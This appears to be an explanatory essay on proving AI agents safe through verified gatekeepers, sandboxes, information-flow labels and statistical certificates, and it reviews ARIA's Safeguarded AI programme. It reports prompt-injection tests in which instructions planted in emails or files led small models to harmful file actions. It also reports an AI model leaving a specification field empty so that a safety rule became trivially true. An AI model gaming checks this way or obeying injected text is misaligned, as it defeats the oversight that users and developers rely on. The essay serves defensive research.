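Galois predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify the compilers and small kernels and then get stuck. The xv6 proof supports the first half of that prediction. The second half is more convincing for complete specifications than for safety properties, which can leave out most of what a program does. Galois itself gives the example of the compiler for the Rust language, which needs no description of a program's purpose to guarantee that an ordinary Rust program makes no memory errors. "Nothing outside this folder changes" is the same kind of property, and it can be stated without defining what a PDF is.

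Inside the folder, making mistakes recoverable avoids the need to define what the user wants. Another contributor to *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* wanted Codex to move files to the Recycle Bin by default, enforce a strict project boundary, and preview large deletions. If the agent can't empty the bin, a proof that it only ever moves files there doesn't depend on which files the user needed. But moving files to the bin doesn't free disk space, which is often the reason for the request.

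### Dickson's three limitations

Andrew Dickson's essay, introduced in the earlier discussion of guaranteed safe AI, states the wider objection in the most detail. Three of the limitations he describes concern the environment. He argues that a proof is about symbols and not the world, that the most important dangers are too complicated to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough to use such a model.

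For the first, Dickson points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

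Faults in verified software follow a similar pattern. The bugs described earlier in xv6's trusted base and in the lean-zip library were all just outside the proved code.

Dickson's main example for the other two limitations is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that proving it will never produce a dangerous virus would require simulating the virus in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting conditions, and a scan of one millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes.

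A computer is much easier to specify. Its state is already a string of symbols, and a program can copy a disk exactly, so the third limitation almost disappears for the agent's own machine. The first limitation leaves only the question of whether the hardware behaves as described. Both limitations apply in full again once an action reaches another machine, whose disk the agent's owner can't read, or a person, whose reaction no formula predicts.

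### Harmless requests to a remote database

A commenter on Dickson's essay, who otherwise favours programs that carry their own proofs, gave an example that involves only software. We can imagine proving that a program never overruns its memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is hard to imagine proving that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in a MySQL 5.1.32 server, an old version of a common database, somewhere on the internet.

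The commenter argues that to prove a program never harms anything else, the specification would have to describe everything else, including faults that nobody has discovered, whereas proving that the program does what we want only requires describing the program. We could avoid this by requiring the program to affect nothing at all, but such a program would be useless.

The code of a single known server is finite, so somebody could in principle include all of it in the environment model, including any bugs. But an agent that browses the web may contact thousands of servers, and their owners don't publish the code or announce when they change it.

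One workable response is to prove a weaker theorem, that the agent causes no irreversible loss unless a server breaks its own published rules. Engineers usually divide responsibility this way, and a person who types an ordinary query isn't blamed for a bug in the database. But if a server does break its rules, the data can still be lost, which the original claim ruled out.

In the same discussion, Steve Omohundro proposes verifying the rest of the infrastructure too, so that each server has a proof that no permitted request can damage it. This would rule out the commenter's example on every server that has such a proof. Older servers without one are still running, and Omohundro expects a difficult period while they remain in use.

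### Ammann's reply and Hatfield-Dodds's rejoinder

Nora Ammann responds that a sound over-approximation can be useful without being exact. For Dickson's virus, she says one could check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell, and refuse to make the sequence if so. This would not require simulating a body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies, a drawback she accepts.

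She adds two protections in case the model is wrong. First, a runtime monitor compares what happens with what the model predicts, and switches to a cautious backup system when they differ. Second, the guarantee can be limited to a short period. A powerful controller might act only while a simpler, trusted one could still bring the system back to safety, so a checker would need to look only a couple of steps ahead.

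Both protections work well for a system that drifts slowly towards danger, such as an electrical grid. They work less well for file deletion, because the first sign that the model of the environment is wrong may be the loss of the files. A monitor would have to detect an earlier, harmless discrepancy before the agent runs the deletion, such as a value of HOME that differs from the model's prediction.

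Short guarantees don't reduce the total risk by themselves either. With the earlier figures of 500 actions and one model error in a thousand steps, 250 two-step guarantees still give a minimum probability of safety of about 61 per cent, the same as one long guarantee. Inspecting the real state of the machine between checks and correcting the model does reduce the risk, but only for errors that leave a visible trace in time.

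Zac Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being empty. He likes the idea of monitoring but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who had a guarantee. He also complained that the programme had produced papers but no working demonstration.

Monitoring is still useful because these guarantees hold only if the model of the environment is right. His stronger claim, that useful over-approximations aren't feasible, is too broad given the xv6 proof. The proof's sandbox result allows for any program, which is about as crude as an over-approximation can be, and it still protects the user's files. Ammann limits her claim to areas that scientists understand well, and excludes chatbots because natural language is too open to specify.

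### A network call after which anything may happen

The crudest model of the network makes the dispute clearer. It represents the state as a pair (l, r), where l is the state of the agent's own machine and r is the state of every other machine. When the agent sends a message, r can change to any state and any reply can arrive.

This model is sound because its possibilities include whatever a remote server really does. Its usefulness depends on the safety specification. If the specification protects only files in l, a proof may still succeed, provided that the local software handles every possible reply safely and a gatekeeper or sandbox stops the agent from obeying a malicious one. Ammann's method works in this case.

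If the specification also protects data in r, the proof fails at the first message, because a server might respond by erasing its archive. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the over-approximation is sound but empty in this case, since the only agents that pass are those that never send anything. They can't fetch a weather forecast or install an update. If the language model runs on its developer's servers, as the most capable ones do, the agent can't even get its next command from the model.

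Neither of Ammann's protections solves this problem. A monitor on the agent's machine can't detect what has happened inside a remote server, and limiting the horizon to one step doesn't help because a single message can do the damage.

To allow any network use, the model of the environment has to limit what a request can do. It might include the assumption that a request to read a web page changes nothing on the server. Web standards call for this, but a badly written site can delete a record when a program follows a link. If the agent logs in to a database with a read-only account, the model might include the assumption that the server enforces the restriction. The proof then allows queries and rules out deletions, unless the server has a bug like the one in the MySQL example. Each such assumption lets the agent do some useful work but makes the proof depend on someone else's software.

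Some of these assumptions are much safer than others. Suppose Lemos's agent had held a password for a test database but not for the production one. The model could then allow for anything happening to the test database, including the loss of every table, and would need only the assumption that the production server rejects programs without a password. The agent could have run the destructive tests any number of times.

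## Proving a checker safe instead of the model

Withholding a database password from an agent protects the database, and we can be sure of this without analysing the model. A gatekeeper extends this idea to finer rules, such as allowing one deletion and refusing another depending on what else is on the machine. The proof is then about the gatekeeper, which is ordinary software and usually far smaller than a language model. Several groups built gatekeepers with proofs in 2026, and their tests give some idea of the guarantee's drawbacks.

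### A rule for deleting files

The induction outlined earlier, in which I is the set of acceptable machine states, needs four conditions:

1. The machine starts in I.
2. Every effect that the agent has on the machine passes through the gatekeeper.
3. The gatekeeper admits an action only if every state that could follow it is in I.
4. Refusing an action leaves the machine in I, and so does anything that other programs do.

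The first state is in I by condition 1. If the machine is in I after n steps, the next step is an admitted action, a refusal or a step by another program, because condition 2 rules out anything else. In each case, the next state is also in I by conditions 3 and 4, so by induction every reachable state is in I. The proof doesn't depend on the model's policy.

Suppose the requirement is that some copy of each file always exists. Let n_f(s) be the number of intact copies of file f in state s, so that I contains the states in which n_f(s) is at least 1 for every protected file. Before each action, the gatekeeper works out k_f, the largest number of copies of f that the action could destroy. It admits the action only if

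n_f(s) − k_f ≥ 1 for every f.

The next state has at least n_f(s) − k_f copies of f, so it is in I.

If a folder holds 40 files and each has one backup, the gatekeeper allows the agent to delete the folder because one copy of each file remains. It then blocks deletion of the backups, because that would leave no copies. Overwriting a file counts as destroying a copy. In the earlier toy example, one changed entry in the policy made the agent delete the only copy of file B. This gatekeeper would have blocked that deletion, and both files would have survived.

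Overestimating k_f is sound but blocks more work, and the gatekeeper has to refuse any script it can't analyse. The xv6 sandbox avoids this problem by checking system calls, which every program has to use.

Condition 4 is easy to forget, but the proof fails if a nightly job that deletes old backups doesn't follow the same rule as the agent. The gatekeeper also has to stop other programs from changing the copies from the time it counts them until the action runs.

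### Who has to find the proof

Counting copies takes simple arithmetic, so the gatekeeper can do the check unaided. Longer programs are harder to check. Suppose an agent writes a script that goes through 10,000 files, copies each one to an archive, compares the two versions and then deletes the original. The script is safe, but proving it requires a statement that stays true each time round the loop, such as "every file still has its original or an identical copy in the archive". Finding such a statement automatically can be hard, but it is much easier to check that a given statement stays true through one pass of the loop.

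Steve Omohundro would therefore have the model supply a proof along with each action. The gatekeeper checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is valid. Wu and colleagues trace the idea to proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1997 for programs from untrusted sources. Meijer compares it with Java and .NET, which check a program's compiled code for certain errors before running it. A model that is bad at finding proofs gets less done, but it can't do any more harm.

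The two designs are more alike than they sound. Meijer says that the agent should produce the proof, but in his worked examples the model only writes a plan, and separate tools look for a proof or a violation. Wu and colleagues object that proofs written by the model take extra computation and may not match the action that runs. A gatekeeper can deal with the mismatch by working out what has to be proved from the action itself, then accepting the model's proof only if it proves that statement.

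The choice between the two designs affects how complicated an action can be before the gatekeeper has to reject it for lack of a proof.

### Covering every effect

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a version of the induction for PocketFlow, a small agent framework. An agent framework is the program that runs the loop and carries out the model's requests. The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its specification.

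In the proof, the language model is a function with no body that may return any value of a type called Action. Dafny has to consider every value, so the proof covers every possible language model. The theorem links a short abstract machine, which obeys the safety policy, to a more detailed model of the framework. Each step of the detailed model must match a step of the abstract machine with the same action, and the match must guarantee that the detailed model's step also obeys the policy. By induction, every event that the detailed model produces obeys the policy.

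The theorem applies to a deployed agent only if condition 2 holds, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. It doesn't cover direct calls to Python, network access from outside the framework, or faults in the operating system or hardware. Moon and Varshney also recommend running the framework in an ordinary sandbox. The trusted base also includes Dafny's compiler, which turns the verified code into Python, and a small piece of code that converts the model's output into a value of type Action.

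PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. If the list includes a tool that deletes files, this policy doesn't limit which files it deletes, but a stricter policy could, because the method allows conditions on an action's arguments.

But proving the checker safe could do little for an agent with a command line. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". The checker would approve the action "run this text", and the proof would establish only that the agent had run some text.

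AI models wrote the specification and the proof. In four runs on two example agents, each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the agent's program. This work happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the agent down. In tests, the compiled program rejected every forbidden action.

The runs also exposed a weakness in the specifications. In half of the runs, the AI model could see the framework's code while it was deciding what to prove. The second example agent didn't fit the template for safety properties, so the model left one of the template's fields empty. A rule that every recorded item must be permitted is true if nothing is ever recorded, so Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification also passed three automatic quality checks. When Moon and Varshney withheld the code, the model filled the field with the nearest equivalent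 in the new agent, and the rule was no longer trivially true. They conclude that another check is needed to confirm that each safety rule applies to something that can happen.

### Translating actions into logic

Condition 3 requires the gatekeeper to determine what an action will do. Wu and colleagues make the agent express each action in a fixed format, which a fixed dictionary translates into a logical formula. The solver Z3 looks for values that satisfy the formula together with the machine's current state and the safety rules. If none exist, the gatekeeper blocks the action.

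Their safety theorem is the induction above. It assumes that the real action does what the formula describes and nothing else. This is reasonable for a bank transfer with an amount and a recipient. For a shell command, most of the difficulty is in showing that the assumption holds, because the command's effects depend on variables, file patterns and other programs.

One of their two scenarios is a transfer system. Its state consists of the total sent so far, o, the daily limit, ℓ, and the agent's privilege level, p. At the start, o = 0, ℓ = 500 and p = 1. Two rules must always hold:

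- o ≤ ℓ
- if ℓ is not 500, then p ≥ 10

After transfers of 300 and 150, the total is 450. The gatekeeper then allows a transfer of 50 and refuses one of 60. It has to keep the running total because a rule about single transfers can't limit their sum.

The gatekeeper made no mistakes with any of the five models that completed the test. A system of access rules that judged each action separately was right only half the time for four of the five. A language model acting as judge was right between 43 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A sixth model produced no valid runs. Wu and colleagues describe the scenarios as illustrations of the mechanism. The theorem predicts a perfect score when the rules describe the whole system, so this result is weak evidence about systems that are harder to describe.

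Wu and colleagues admit an action if the solver finds one outcome consistent with the rules. That is enough in the transfer system because each action has exactly one outcome. If an action could turn out in several ways, the same test would admit it even if only one of them was safe. For such actions, a sound gatekeeper has to use the solver to look for a harmful outcome and admit the action only if there isn't one.

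### Actions that somebody else's text chose

A payment of £50 to a supplier has the same effect on the bank balance whether the instruction came from the user or from a malicious email. To tell these cases apart, the gatekeeper needs information about the instruction's source.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. In the paper's examples, a value can be labelled "untrusted", "secret", both or neither. Anything the program computes from an untrusted value is also untrusted. A conversation with the model takes on the labels of everything sent in it, so once an agent has read an untrusted email, the model's later replies in that conversation are untrusted too. A payment tool can then reject requests based on those replies.

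This would soon make the agent useless if it had only one conversation. LLMbda therefore lets a program fork the conversation, read the email in the copy, and then go back to the original. The result from the copy keeps its "untrusted" label, but the original conversation stays clean unless the program sends it that result.

The main theorem is a form of noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in data that should have no influence, the protected results have the same probabilities in both. The guarantee excludes whether the program finishes. It applies to every program in the language, including code the model writes while the agent is running. Sometimes a program has to treat untrusted data as trusted, and LLMbda has an explicit command for this. A second theorem shows that using the command doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

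Garby and colleagues proved all this in Lean for the same interpreter that calls the model. They tested an agent on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The theorem doesn't guarantee a perfect score, because whoever writes the agent chooses the labels and when to override them.

The test also suggests that how much usefulness an agent loses to safety checks depends partly on its design. CaMeL, an earlier system that also tracks where data comes from but has no comparable proof, completed about half as many tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. The LLMbda agent, whose checks are always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off.

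Meijer addresses the same problem by having the model write its whole plan before any email arrives, so text in an email can't add a step. But the agent also can't change its plan after reading the email, except in ways it wrote down beforehand. Meijer thinks planning in code probably helps models reason, but says nobody has formally measured the effect.

Noninterference limits who can influence an action. It doesn't prevent the model from misunderstanding a trusted request and deleting the wrong file, so an agent that handles files would also need a rule about copies.

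### Certificates from recorded tool calls

The gatekeepers described so far need rules that specify what each action does. Baheri and Wei instead estimate the effects from records of earlier tool calls and derive a bound on the probability of harm.

The method first replaces the transcript of the agent's work with a few yes-or-no facts. The file-system test uses four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has issued a destructive call. Each of the 16 combinations of these facts is a state, and with six possible actions in each state, there are 96 state-action pairs. An engineer lists the possible results of each pair, and the probabilities of those results are estimated from the records.

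Every estimate comes with a margin of error:

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2)R / δ ) )

Here n is the number of recorded results used for the pair, k is the number of possible results, R is the number of pairs, and δ is the acceptable chance that any of the margins is wrong. β limits the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities. With 4,000 records, two possible results, 96 pairs and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.064, so each true probability is within 3.2 percentage points of its estimate. If a pair has too few records, the method allows any probabilities for it.

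The calculation then works backwards from the end of the task. V₀(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. With k actions left, V is always 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the agent has halted, and in any other state

V_k(s) = max over a and q of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′),

where a ranges over the permitted actions and q over the probabilities that the margins allow. This assumes the worst about both the model and the environment. If the value at the start is too high, the program forbids another pair and calculates again.

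The certificate's confidence level, 1 − δ, is the confidence that the records were representative enough for the margins to hold. If the margins hold, V at the start of the task is an upper limit on the risk from any model that obeys the table. The limit doesn't cover an eleventh action in a task certified for ten, or a result the engineer left off the list.

It also applies to one task at a time. In a simulated grid where Baheri and Wei could calculate the true risk, the certificate for one table capped the chance of harm at 7.2 per cent per task, and the true worst case was 0.9 per cent. Even at 0.9 per cent, an adversary that ran 100 such tasks would have about a 60 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

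The records don't need to contain any accidents. In the file-system test, they came from a careful scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler method, which treated anything missing from the records as impossible, certified zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversary then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's method forbade about four of the 96 pairs, and the adversary caused no harm.

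They then let language models choose the actions. In about a quarter of the episodes, they put a malicious instruction in the first file the agent read. The table shows four of the seven controllers they tested. With the gatekeeper on, none of the seven caused harm in 1,050 episodes.

| Controller | Harm without gatekeeper | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Refusals per 100 actions carried out |
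|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the gatekeeper because it tended to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the gatekeeper blocked the change and prompted it again, the model went back to get the confirmation. The smallest model always tried the forbidden command first and never completed a task.

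All of this assumes that the four facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether the previous state helps predict the next one. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven pairs with enough data. Passing the test doesn't prove that the facts are sufficient, because the records may not show the missing dependence. If the history can shift a pair's probabilities by a total of η, the bound for T actions rises by at most Tη/2. For ten actions and η = 0.02, that is up to 10 percentage points, which is more than many users would accept for a risk of permanent loss.

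### Delays, refusals and approvals

Delay is the smallest of the drawbacks. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Z3 took 0.44 milliseconds on average to check an action, so a task of 500 actions would need about a fifth of a second of checking. The language model acting as judge took about 15 seconds per decision, or more than two hours for the same task. Z3's time excludes putting the action into the required format, so the comparison overstates its advantage. More complicated rules would also take longer to check.

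Refusals are a bigger drawback. At the rates in the table, the checker would refuse about 33 actions in a 500-action task with the 7-billion-parameter model, and more than 200 with the 3-billion-parameter model. In Baheri and Wei's experiment, the model tried again after a refusal, and the task stopped after four refusals in a row.

A gatekeeper could instead ask the user each time. Meijer expects this to cause security fatigue, in which people who see many warnings click "Allow" without reading them, but he gives no measurements. Approving an action without reading the warning adds nothing to the guarantee. Each approval also leaves a gap in the proof unless the theorem assumes that the person is right.

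Some requirements can't be written as rules about actions. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation because judging them requires interpreting what the model has written. This limits what can be proved about irreversible actions, since sending a message is one of them. A gatekeeper can check that an email goes to an approved address, but not whether it promises a customer something the company can't deliver. The developer then has to block emails to customers, have a person read them, or leave them out of the guarantee.

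Wu and colleagues admit that their proofs cover only the rules somebody thought to write down. They consider the method better suited to a short list of absolute prohibitions than to general business rules, so it should suit a rule like "never delete the last copy".

### Read-only machines and snapshots

The proof is easiest on a machine where the agent can only read. No action destroys a copy of anything, so k_f is always 0 and the gatekeeper has nothing to calculate. The agent can search documents, explain an error or suggest a change to a program, but somebody else has to make the change.

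A checker can allow more actions if the machine saves a snapshot of its disk before each one, in a store that the agent can't alter. The invariant is that the store holds every earlier version, and each step preserves it because steps only add to the store. If a verified program can restore any version, the agent can run scripts that nobody has analysed, since the worst they can do is ruin the working copy. This removes the main weakness of the file-counting rule, which has to refuse unknown scripts.

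If the machine saved a complete copy of a one-terabyte disk for each of 500 actions, the store would need 500 terabytes. If each action changes 100 megabytes and the machine saves only the changes, the store needs 50 gigabytes, which is easily manageable. But the store eventually fills up, and the machine must then either stop or discard old versions. Discarding them makes the agent's earlier deletions permanent.

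A machine that keeps everything also can't carry out a request to permanently erase something, such as a former customer's personal data. Permanent erasure is irreversible, so an agent proven never to take an irreversible action will never do it.

Snapshots don't help with anything that leaves the machine either. To keep the guarantee, the developer has to cut off email, payments and most other network use. The agent can still write and test a program in isolation, but copying the finished program onto a live server can cause permanent damage and needs its own check. The restriction is milder in Wu and colleagues' second scenario, where an agent that has read confidential data can't connect to the public internet for the rest of the session. This kept the data in during a 12-round test, but it would also stop an honest agent from looking something up online.

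### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, began a £59 million programme in 2024 to develop gatekeepers for powerful AI. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 position paper on guaranteed safe AI. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a gatekeeper.

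The plan had three parts: to build languages and software for environment models, specifications and proofs; to train AI systems to use them; and to apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains.

ARIA dropped the second part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that it would probably have selected no teams, because it now expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities without its help. Nora Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple, who remains a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she writes that the £18 million set aside for this work went to the software tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

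Neither reason challenges the logic of gatekeepers. The first partly helps them, since models that are good at mathematics can supply the proofs. The second is a bigger problem for the original aim, because a gatekeeper protects only the machines whose owners install one. ARIA had also assumed that the most dangerous AI systems might not become openly available, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now calls that assumption false.

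The tools still follow the principle that a proof should be easier to check than to find. Ammann is particularly interested in neural certificates for systems with too many states to search. A neural certificate is a function that gives each state a number. If every harmful state has a number above some threshold, and no permitted step can raise the number past that threshold, a system that starts below it never reaches a harmful state. An AI system can train a small neural network to act as the function. The checker must still prove that the network has the required properties, but that is a much smaller problem than proving something about a language model.

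As of December 2026, the programme focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA has cancelled its second call for projects on physical systems, although earlier projects in that area will run to completion. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, a rolling call for further cybersecurity projects is open. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
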